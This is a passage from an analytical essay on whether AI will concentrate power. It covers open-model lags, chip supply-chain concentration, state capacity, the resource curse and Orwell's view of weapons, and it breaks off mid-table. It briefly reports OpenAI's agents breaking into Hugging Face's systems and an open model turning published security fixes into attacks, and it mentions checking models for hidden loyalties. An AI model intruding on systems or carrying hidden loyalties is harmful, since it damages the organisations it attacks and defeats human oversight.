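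Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this view as models have improved. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one arguing that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects, and another, from June 2026, arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. An August 2026 essay reports that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If that remained true, the leader couldn't rely on its models to develop their successors, and the compounding that Amodei fears would be much weaker. But the essay's evidence comes from two case studies, and the essay describes it as early.

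The argument is weakest for users who face few of the obstacles found in radiology, such as licensing, hospitals' fear of lawsuits, and patients' wish to talk to a doctor. An AI company can use its own models for its own research with few such obstacles, and a ruler can order his security service to adopt a system within days. How fast a few determined users can move may therefore matter more than average adoption across an economy. Forethought's worry about exclusive access, for example, applies even if most of the country has automated nothing.

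There is also some tension between expecting capability to spread fast and expecting organisations to adopt it slowly. Publishing a model's parameters takes an afternoon, but a rival still has to build products and change its working practices before the model adds to its power. If the leader adapts quickly and everyone else adapts slowly, the gap in power could widen while the gap in test scores stayed the same. In the earlier growth model, this would mean a low rate of diffusion, c. The two expectations fit together best if leaders are also slow to adapt, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

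### What the centre cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a deeper reason to expect limits on central control in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued against economic planning. To work out the best use of resources, a planner would need to know every resource and every need, but nobody has all that information in one place. Much of it concerns what Hayek called the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipping agent knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine will break if it runs all night. Such facts change daily, and aggregate statistics leave them out.

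Prices solve part of the problem. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Each combines the price with what he knows about his own workshop. A central office would have to collect all that local knowledge before sending out instructions, and by then the facts might have changed. Societies that leave decisions to the people on the spot should therefore outperform those that don't. The same reasoning applies inside a company and helps explain the inefficiency that, in Buterin's account, has held back large organisations.

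In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) argue that Hayek's conclusion depends on knowledge being hard to get out of people's heads and hard to use once collected, and that AI could make both easier. Sensors, recorded calls and AI assistants that watch people work can turn a foreman's sense of his machines into data. An AI system can read ten thousand daily reports, more than a head office could ever get through.

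They connect this with a theory of ownership. If only the foreman knows how to run the machine well, it makes sense for him to have a say over it, or even own it, because otherwise he has little reason to use his knowledge fully. Once that knowledge can exist outside his head, the case for giving him control weakens. The company can own both the machine and the knowledge, and he has less to bargain with. So AI might shift decisions and ownership towards the centre even if nobody meant to take power from anyone.

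Some past information technologies have spread power, while others have concentrated it. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied manufacturers in the United States and Europe. They asked, among other things, how much plant managers could invest and whom they could hire without permission from headquarters. Plant managers who had software with detailed production data had more freedom, because they could solve more problems themselves. Where firms had internal networks, managers and workers had less freedom, because it was easier to refer questions to their superiors.

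Monitoring has more clearly favoured company owners. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), George Baker and Thomas Hubbard studied American lorries after companies began fitting them with computers that recorded how they were driven. Before that, drivers took better care of lorries they owned. Once companies could check on the driving, ownership shifted from drivers to companies.

AI can give a plant manager expert advice on the spot, carry questions to headquarters and monitor drivers, all at the same time. The history of firms therefore gives no general answer, and much depends on who sets the system up and what they want from it. In an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even artificial general intelligence would bring a truly post-human bureaucracy.

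Whatever computers can do, Hayek's argument shows only that central control is wasteful, and a wasteful ruler can stay in power for a long time. The Soviet Union lasted about seven decades despite many years of bad harvests and shoddy goods. A ruler can stay in charge without knowing how best to use the country's resources, as long as he knows who is organising against him. Watching for opponents is a much narrower task than running an economy, and AI seems well suited to it. Hayek's argument is more reassuring about companies that still have competitors, because they lose money if they manage badly.

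### Using a model and controlling it

Buterin accepts that technology still spreads, but he distinguishes between using a product and controlling it. Someone in a poor country can have the same phone as a billionaire, but neither can change how it works, and the manufacturer can alter it for both of them overnight. A service that reaches a billion people can therefore spread its benefits widely while one company keeps all the control.

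Users of closed AI models can lose access to them. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 a day later, and no company or government could remotely switch off the copies people downloaded. AISI lists this among the benefits of open models, along with privacy, since users don't have to send their data back to the developer.

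Open-weight models are therefore more important than their test scores alone would indicate, because they spread control as well as use. But running them can require expensive hardware. GLM-5.3, which followed in August, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes of memory, so running the model properly takes a server with several AI chips, which a company or university can afford but most households can't. Smaller models narrow this gap. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

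Chips are the harder problem for this view. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of the industry is, from the models down to the metals in the chips. He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the standard measure in competition law, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. Ten equal suppliers score 1,000 (ten times 10 squared), and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce it.

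| Layer, July 2026 | Largest share | Index | Equal suppliers with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19 per cent, one company | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63 per cent, three companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57 per cent, one company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90 per cent, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100 per cent, ASML | 10,000 | 1 |
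| Production of gallium, a metal used in chips | 99 per cent, China | 9,804 | 1.02 |

The AI supply chain is much more concentrated closer to the physical inputs. One company sells about 86 per cent of AI chips. Models are less concentrated than hardware, which supports people who expect models to spread, but it also supports their critics, because a published model is of little use to someone who can't get hardware. The supply of these inputs matters more than their price. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise barely changes the total, but the chip can't be made without it. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States the following year.

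The low figure for models may understate concentration. It comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models, and its users are the people most likely to shop around. People who only use ChatGPT aren't counted. Akimitsu himself warns that the data are a snapshot from a single platform. Concentration is also much higher when measured by country. For organisations that produce leading models, the index is around 500 by company, but by country it has risen since 2023 from about 3,000 to above 5,000, because almost all of these organisations are now in China or the United States.

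Still, the monopolies belong to different companies and countries. A Dutch company makes the machines that print chips, a Taiwanese company packages them, and China refines the gallium. None of them could build a leading AI system alone, but any of them could make it very hard for someone else to build one. A would-be ruler who needed a steady supply of new chips would have to keep all of them, or at least their governments, on his side. That is a real check on his power, but a fragile one, because it would disappear if one actor gained control of several layers of the supply chain, and because chips already in a data centre keep working after a supplier cuts him off.

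Akimitsu also finds that most of the concentration in minerals is man-made and could be changed. For every mineral with reported reserves, deposits are more widely spread than refineries. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, though most of it is mined in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Other countries could build refineries if they were willing to pay for them and wait.

### The strongest tools go to selected users

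The measured lags describe models that outsiders can test, so they may not reflect what a few chosen customers can use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Hacking is thus both the ability most useful for attacking other people's institutions and the one that companies restrict most, so the conflict between safety and exclusive access already arises in practice.

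Restricted models may also be widening their lead over open ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open models will match them. The early evidence is mixed. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at attacking systems. Epoch AI's October figure puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August, that means January or February, before the April jump.

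The Decoder raises distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's shortfall. If followers rely heavily on distillation, they depend on leaders offering their best models to the public. A leader that kept its strongest system for registered customers would then slow its followers down, even if it didn't intend to. This matters for the whole argument because the short lags of recent years occurred when companies usually sold access to their best models soon after finishing them.

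The labs behind the leaders have also begun to hesitate before publishing their models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai then published the parameters, but a future developer with a more dangerous model might withhold its own. The view that power will stay spread out depends on some developer continuing to publish.

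### When spreading a tool makes people want more control

Even if dangerous abilities spread, power might not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning useful, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one in a kitchen.

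The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point develop abilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone abhors, countries can't reliably solve their worst shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction. Wide access to such abilities is dangerous even if very few people would misuse them. If a hundred million people could make a weapon that could destroy a city, and one in a million of them would use it, about a hundred people would do so.

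Bostrom thinks that surviving a black ball of this kind would require very effective preventive policing, perhaps with everyone under constant surveillance, and that some dangers would also require strong global governance. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that such a system could support tyranny. But people who had lived through a few attacks might demand it anyway. Spreading destructive power to everyone could therefore leave far more power at the centre than before.

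Part of this has become less hypothetical. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes for six releases into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This is very far from destroying a city, but it shows an open model giving almost anyone an ability that used to take a skilled specialist. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects security fears to have political results soon. In *Locked Down*, he predicts that states will take closer control of the most advanced AI, and worries that this control could become entrenched. He wants security measures that also distribute some of the power.

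Buterin replies that people should spread defensive technology as well, and faster, which he calls defensive acceleration. His examples include air filters that make epidemics less likely, and software that developers can prove is free of certain kinds of flaw. If ordinary people and small countries could protect themselves, they would have less reason to accept a powerful protector. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say that trying to keep dangerous AI in a few hands is brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. They admit that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

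In one encouraging case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

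The critic seems right about hospitals, which is a problem for anyone who takes comfort in slow adoption. Slow adoption would keep a new technology from transforming society overnight, but it also keeps old software running on hospital computers. Defence works best where one party can protect many others quickly, such as by updating a browser automatically. Defending against disease is much harder because filters have to go into millions of buildings. Nobody knows in advance whether a black ball would allow any defence at all. Buterin's approach lowers the demand for central control but probably can't remove it.

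One compromise is to make most AI abilities public and restrict access to the most dangerous. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) proposes this kind of tiered access as part of a deliberately pluralist system. It argues that the United States can beat China at advanced AI but not at centralisation. As with Forethought's proposal for shared access, tiers would help only if several independent bodies decided who could use the most dangerous abilities.

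### Measurements that would favour this view

The lag of open models is worth tracking in points as well as months, because if progress doubled in speed, a steady four-month lag would mean a gap in ability twice as large. A gap in points that stayed level or shrank during a period of faster progress would favour the view, if measured on private tests that developers couldn't prepare for. It would suggest that followers speed up along with the leader, which the growth model left open. The turnover figures would mean more if they counted companies or countries and ignored differences too small to matter.

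Two useful measures of who controls AI are the share of AI work that runs on models users hold themselves and the number of suppliers for chip packaging and for the machines that print advanced chips. Either would take years to change. Security researchers can already compare how long it takes to turn a published fix into an attack with how long it takes for most users to install the update. If most users started installing updates before attacks were ready, there would be less pressure to restrict access to models.

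The most informative measurement would probably be the gap between what AI companies use internally, or sell to registered customers, and what anyone else can get. Public tests mostly don't measure this gap. If it stayed at a few months, even for hacking and AI research, that would be strong evidence for this view. If it grew to two years while the published lag stayed at four months, the figures that now look most reassuring would not show how far ahead the companies were.

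## Whether a strong state protects against concentration or invites it

If an AI company kept a two-year lead secret, the public would depend on the government to discover it and respond. The government would need money, experts and legal powers to do that, but anyone who captured the state could use them too. So whether it is wise to strengthen the state depends largely on how far the constraints on rulers can be trusted to hold.

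### The state as counterweight

Unlike customers, rivals or newspapers, a government can demand a company's internal records, tax its profits, break it up and, as a last resort, send police to its data centres. Taking these powers away from the government wouldn't make the company any weaker. In Haiti, the police lost control of much of the capital, and by 2024 armed gangs held about four-fifths of it, according to United Nations estimates. Ordinary Haitians did not become freer as the state grew weaker, because the gangs charged them tolls at roadblocks.

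State capacity matters most against people who can afford to resist. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give an example from the United States, where the tax authority has often audited people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. Rich people's returns are much more complicated, so a tax authority that loses its skilled staff can still audit the poor but not the rich. Better AI could help it check the complicated returns.

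But software alone wouldn't be enough. Bullock and colleagues also describe a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department was still slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

Governments have particularly little capacity in AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that the state's retreat from funding and governing frontier technology left private companies with the expertise, and therefore with the authority to define what the technology is for. A government that can't test a model has to rely on what the developer tells it. This would matter a great deal if human-level AI radically concentrated the world economy and broke democratic institutions, an outcome that Carvalho (2025), at the University of Oxford, treats as unlikely but very severe. A government that waited to hire experts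 until it saw this happening might be too late.

### The state as prize

The opposing view is that a strong state invites concentration, because it already controls more force than anyone else in the country. A company head who wanted to rule would need soldiers, police, courts and tax records, and capturing the state would provide all of them at once. Amodei ranks AI companies below governments as a threat partly because companies lack these powers, but that is reassuring only while companies and governments stay separate.

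Later rulers can also misuse state capacity that was built for good reasons. Before the Second World War the Netherlands had an unusually complete population register, which recorded people's religion. Nobody who designed it had intended to help with a genocide, but after the invasion of 1940 the German occupiers used it to find Jews. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians disagree about how much of this difference the register explains.

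Suppose a plotter has a 1 per cent chance of capturing a state. If new technology doubles what he could do with it, the attempt becomes twice as attractive, and constraints would have to halve his chance of success to offset this. A capable state is also harder to capture, though mostly for outsiders, because good police uncover plots. A president or a security chief already commands the police, so extra state capacity gives him both more power to gain and better means of seizing it.

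### One government-led AI project

These two positions conflict over a proposal to merge the leading Western AI developers into one project, probably under the American government. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this merger with leaving several projects to compete.

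A single project would end the race that gives each Western company a reason to neglect safety. It could also pool the companies' computing power and extend the lead over China, which could let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage. Spies would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government could use its own resources to protect the project. Even *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, accepts that many developers may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

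There is also a democratic argument for the project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world. If someone will hold that much power, an elected government may seem a better choice than a company's shareholders.

One argument against a single AI project is that competitors have the expertise to notice a rival's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good products to survive, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would be able to check them for hidden loyalties. It would probably also be closer to the White House, since a president can work more closely with one project than with five.

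The benefits are uncertain too, because pooling computing power might produce a smaller lead than supporters expect, or none. China might respond by centralising its own developers and trying harder to steal the American project's work, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic.

Governments could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would be as robust as competition, because companies have to compete to survive, whereas a government can reverse a policy. It also asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it became hugely powerful. Its best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", though it calls the paper a rough research note and says nobody should be very confident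 either way.

The objection about reversible rules seems right, but it also applies to the alternative of having several projects. Forethought's case for that alternative relies on the government to regulate the race between them and require strong security. The government would need enforceable laws and staff who understand the technology. So even if a single project is a bad idea, the state still needs to be strong. A regulator able to inspect five companies would have considerable capacity without owning any of them.

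### How both can be right

Thomas Jefferson and Alexander Hamilton had a similar argument in the eighteenth century. Jefferson wanted to keep power local, while Hamilton wanted a strong federal government. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) points out that the constitution made room for both aims by dividing power within a government that could still act. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson generalise the idea, arguing that liberty survives only where the state and society are both powerful and neither dominates the other. Otherwise, they argue, the state is either too weak to protect people or too strong for them to resist.

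*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turns this into a formal model with two players, the elite that controls the state and the rest of society. Each has a capacity between 0 and 1. The elite's is state capacity, and society's is people's ability to organise and act together, which also keeps constraints on rulers in force. Both capacities decline without continued investment. Building either from a low level takes extra investment because, for example, a first tax system needs trained staff across the country before it raises much money.

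The two sides then compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if its capacity exceeds society's by more than a random amount, which represents luck. Extra capacity is most likely to change the result when the two sides are nearly equal, so both have less reason to invest when one is far ahead.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows where this leads. Suppose that the benefit of a little more capacity is 1 minus the gap between the two sides. Investing enough to offset wear costs 0.4 at the margin, and a side with a capacity below 0.4 also pays an extra cost equal to its shortfall. A side's capacity then grows if

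1 − gap > 0.4 + shortfall

and shrinks if the left-hand side is smaller. The greater the difference, the faster the change.

| Society at the start | State at the start | Society in the end | State in the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | Weak state |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | Inclusive state |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Inclusive state |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | Despotic state |

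The state has 0.2 more capacity in the second row than in the first, and the country ends up inclusive instead of nearly stateless. The same increase from the third row to the fourth makes the country despotic. In the last row, society holds steady at first, but the state keeps growing, and the gap widens until people have too little chance of winning to keep investing.

So people who want a stronger state and people who fear one could both be right, about different countries or about the same country at different times. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the effect of a war also depends on how evenly matched the state and society were beforehand, though scholars have often credited war with building states.

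The despotic state also ends up with less capacity than the inclusive one, because its elite no longer faces much competition. A ruler may still reasonably prefer the despotic state, because with these numbers, and luck that follows the same pattern, the elite wins 92 per cent of conflicts there and only half of them in the inclusive one.

### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with European history. From 1291, local assemblies in Switzerland swore to help one another and to reject judges who had bought their office. The threat from the Habsburgs, the dynasty that claimed authority over them, pushed the Swiss to build common institutions while keeping their assemblies.

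Prussia began with representative bodies too, called Estates. In 1653 its ruler, Frederick William, obtained 530,000 thalers from one of them, to be paid over six years, and the right to collect the money himself. In return he exempted the nobility from tax. This agreement gave him the means to rule without the Estates. He used the new officials to tax without consent, took away the Estates' militias and had leading opponents arrested. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters.

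In Montenegro, clans resisted almost any central authority. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several of them revolted, and a member of one assassinated him in 1860.

The comparison fits the model well, but Acemoglu and Robinson chose the three cases themselves, so the cases can't test it. The evidence that inclusive states have more capacity is especially weak. Prussia collected about 5 per cent of national income in tax in 1860, while the Swiss central government collected only about 1.8 per cent. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that total Swiss taxation was about 10 per cent, but they found no historical figures for the cantons, which collected most of it. They infer the total partly from how taxes are divided in modern Switzerland.

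How much the starting point matters also depends on how patient both sides are. If both care enough about the distant future, the weak and despotic outcomes disappear, and every country eventually becomes inclusive, even after a bad start. Society keeps investing even when it is far behind, because the eventual benefits outweigh years of losses. Real rulers and protest movements are probably not that patient.

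A more serious gap for this question is that the model leaves out private companies. A very rich company is outside the state, so it seems to belong to society, and society could look powerful because that one company is. But the company's ability to resist taxation doesn't help ordinary people organise, and it might use its strength to capture the state.

It would also help to know where a country stands now. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four AI models score twelve countries on both kinds of power, decade by decade. Most ended up roughly where the theory puts them, but Zambia, which Songhori had expected to be a state mainly on paper, scored inside the corridor. Changes in the state scores barely correlated with changes in an established expert index, partly because that index measures only control of territory. The account of Congo also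 puts Mobutu's regime before independence in 1960, although he took power in 1965. Songhori calls the exercise a proof of concept, and no government should use it to decide whether it can safely add more state capacity.

### How AI could push a country out on either side

Bullock and colleagues apply the corridor to AGI and use the book's names for the two dangers, the despotic Leviathan and the absent Leviathan. The names come from Thomas Hobbes's image of the state as a giant.

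The state could become despotic because AI makes people much easier to watch. Governments can regulate only what they can see, and for most of history they have seen little. Bullock and colleagues mention a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Police mostly ignore people who do this, but once software did it, regulators could see every case. If cameras and AI recorded all minor offences, almost everyone would have one on record, and an official who wanted to punish a critic could look up the critic's offences.

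AI would also change who makes decisions inside the government. A welfare officer can recognise an unusual case, and a police officer can let someone off with a warning. As software takes over, an agency can centralise these judgements in one system, which would be faster and perhaps fairer. Bullock and colleagues warn that very few people would end up making the decisions unless decentralised control is deliberately built in. Centralising decisions in this way would remove the kind of official who slowed Yoon's orders in Seoul.

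The absent Leviathan could result if companies, criminals and ordinary citizens adopted AI faster than the government did. They could use it to design financial structures that tax inspectors can't follow, or overwhelm officials with the activity of billions of AI agents. Organisations built around AI might provide services so much better than the state's that people saw no reason to keep obeying or funding the state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* treats something like this as the default outcome, in which slow governments either fragment or shrink to a few core tasks.

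Bullock argues in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that bad actors can outmaneuver a government that adopts AI too slowly, while a government that adopts it too quickly and without safeguards may enable mass surveillance. But a country could make both mistakes at once. Its police might adopt AI within months while its competition authority and tax office took ten years. The state would then be stronger against its citizens and weaker against its largest companies. A single measure of state capacity would hide this combination, which seems more likely to lead to concentrated power than either mistake alone.

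Society can also weaken while the state's strength stays the same. In the numerical example, a society with a strength of 0.25 and a state with a strength of 0.5 develop into an inclusive state. If automation made strikes useless and reduced society's strength to 0.15, a state still starting at 0.5 would become despotic.

Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, human oversight of automated agencies, better tools for public consultation and more research into how AI systems reach decisions. Most of these would require the government to limit itself. Privacy technology is an exception because citizens could use it without official approval, but it may hide fraudsters from the tax office as well as dissidents from the secret police. Bullock and colleagues accept this risk and suggest legal procedures for breaking privacy in specific circumstances. Courts would then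 need to be independent enough to refuse some requests to break it.

### What institutions do with a windfall

If the starting point matters this much, countries with different institutions should react differently to the same shock. The discovery of oil or minerals is close to a test of this. The "resource curse" is economists' term for the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly or have worse governments. Norway and Nigeria both export a lot of oil, with very different results.

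Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik offered an explanation in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006). In their model, people with business talent choose between producing, which creates new income, and grabbing, which means using corruption or political influence to compete for resource income. Institutions determine λ, a producer's share of the resource income as a fraction of a grabber's. Grabbers get all of that income when λ is 0, and both get equal shares when λ is 1.

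Let R be the resource income and P the total profit if everyone produces. In that case each person receives an equal part of R + P. Someone who switched to grabbing would give up his profit but receive 1/λ times a producer's share of the resource income. He gains nothing from switching as long as R + P is at least R/λ, which means that

λ ≥ R / (R + P)

A larger windfall therefore requires better institutions. Take 100 people who would each earn 10 from producing, so that P is 1,000, in a country where λ is 0.4:

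| Resource income | λ needed for everyone to produce | People who produce | Income from production | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.33 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 67 | 667 | 1,667 |
| 1,500 | 0.60 | 17 | 167 | 1,667 |

The last 500 of resource income adds nothing to the total because it draws so many people away from production. These figures assume that each producer's profit stays the same. In the full model, producers are also one another's customers, so each one who leaves makes the rest less profitable, and total income falls.

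Mehlum, Moene and Torvik then compared economic growth in 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources by the share of primary exports in national income in 1970, and institutions by an index from 0 to 1. Their regression included an interaction term, which multiplies the two together and so lets the effect of resources depend on the quality of institutions. They estimated this effect as

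−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

At an institutional quality score of 0.5, a country whose resource exports were 10 percentage points higher as a share of income grew about 0.66 percentage points a year more slowly. Very good institutions could apparently remove this resource curse, since the effect reached zero at a score of 0.93 (14.34 divided by 15.40), but only 15 of the 87 countries scored higher than that.

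The index averages five ratings that mix the two kinds of institutional strength. The rating for bureaucratic quality mainly measures state capacity, while the ratings for the risks that a government will seize property or break its contracts mainly measure constraints on rulers. Corruption and the rule of law involve both. The study therefore can't show whether Norway benefited more from competent officials or from a parliament that could remove its ministers. The ratings also date from the 1980s, more than halfway through the period, so slow growth might have weakened the institutions as well as resulted from their weakness.

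Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte raised a different objection in 2008. A country can have a high share of resource exports because it has a lot of oil or because the rest of its economy has failed. When they measured resources in the ground instead, they found that countries with more resources grew faster.

### Whether oil causes autocracy

For concentrated power, oil's effect on government matters more than its effect on growth. Oil-rich countries are less democratic on average, and the usual explanation is that their rulers don't depend on taxpayers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this explanation in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that we learn little from comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, because the two differ in many ways unrelated to oil. Perhaps countries with weak institutions come to depend on oil because they fail to develop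 other industries.

They instead followed countries over long periods, some starting in the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it grew more dependent on resources. They also compared resource producers with resource-poor countries in the same region. They found no general tendency towards autocracy, and in many of their tests more resource income went with more democracy.

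Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's political effect had changed partway through the long period studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled most oil production in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect far more of the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after about 1980, though not before.

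David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark (2014) examined separately how dependence on resources affects autocracies and democracies, two questions that earlier work had often combined. They found that it made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no noticeable effect on whether democracies survived. This is roughly consistent with the corridor, since the same windfall has different effects from different starting points. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power once they control it, but not that oil turns democracies into autocracies.

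### How far AI income resembles oil income

A difference in ownership weakens Drago and Laine's comparison between AI and oil. In most countries the state owns the oil in the ground, whereas income from AI goes first to private companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, this difference matters a great deal, because oil had its political effect only when governments took control of the money. Private ownership might protect citizens from a government with its own source of wealth, though the owners would then have the money to try to capture the government. A single government-led project that also collected the profits would make AI much more like nationalised oil.

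AI could also be harder to tax than oil. Norway can tax oil profits at 78 per cent partly because companies cannot move the oil fields. Data centres are difficult to move too, but a company can build the next one elsewhere or shift its profits to another country. A state would need considerable capacity, and probably agreements with other states, to collect a similar share of AI profits.

The size of the windfall may be the most important difference. In the model of producing and grabbing, if AI income were nine times what people could earn by producing, λ would have to be at least 0.9 for everyone to keep producing. At 99 times, it would have to be at least 0.99. Yet the economic damage from grabbing would shrink, because the abandoned production would be a small part of total income. A country could keep growing quickly while its most talented people did little except compete for influence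 over whoever controlled the machines. Growth figures, which first drew economists' attention to the resource curse, would not reveal this problem.

The finding that democracies usually survive oil wealth is encouraging, but it comes from countries that still needed people for most other work. Norway's oil wealth did not replace its teachers, engineers or soldiers. AI might replace all of them, and the history of oil states doesn't show how a democracy would respond to that.

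## Whether rulers still need many people

Even oil-rich rulers have needed people to guard the wells and fight their wars, and people disagree about whether AI could replace these guards and soldiers. Armies provide the longest record on this question, because new weapons have repeatedly changed how many soldiers a state needs.

### Orwell's rule

In October 1945, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because almost any country could make a musket. Rifles were harder to make but easy to smuggle, so Boers and Moroccans could fight for their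 independence.

The atom bomb took an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, so Orwell expected two or three super-states to divide the world and rule over people who could no longer revolt. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but these weapons are of little use for governing people. Within thirty years of Orwell's prediction, most European colonies were independent, and fighters in Algeria and Vietnam had outlasted France and the United States, which had far costlier weapons.

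The rule also fits earlier centuries poorly. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay, revives a version of it, arguing that armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy and guns favoured the masses. One commenter replied that longbows, pikes and early firearms were challenging mounted knights from about 1200, and convincingly by 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. England is an awkward case for Orwell, who counted the longbow as a democratic weapon. Its archers, mostly commoners, won at Agincourt in 1415, but in 1430 Parliament narrowed the vote in county elections to men with land worth forty shillings a year. Swiss pikemen did come from places with popular assemblies, but Spain's kings used pikes and firearms just as successfully.

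Orwell said his rule had exceptions, so a few cases can't refute it. A more serious problem is that he conflated a weapon's cost with the number of people needed to use it. Another commenter on the 2026 essay mentions the trireme, the warship Athens used to build its empire. Triremes were expensive, but each needed about 170 rowers, most of them from the middle and lower classes. A Greek pamphlet from the fifth century BC linked poorer Athenians' political rights to their service in the fleet. If people are protected because rulers need their willing service, an expensive weapon with a large crew may threaten freedom less than a cheap one that works by itself.

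### What made mass armies possible

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, examined what determined that need for soldiers in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They counted troops under national command meant for use against foreign enemies, and left out reserves, colonial troops and domestic police. For the years since 1815 they used an existing database of wars. For earlier years they used histories of each army and, wherever possible, counted the men who actually served, because states tended to exaggerate their troop numbers. Their main tests cover 443 observations, each of one country in one year of war.

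| Century | Average army of a great power at war | Average share of the population |
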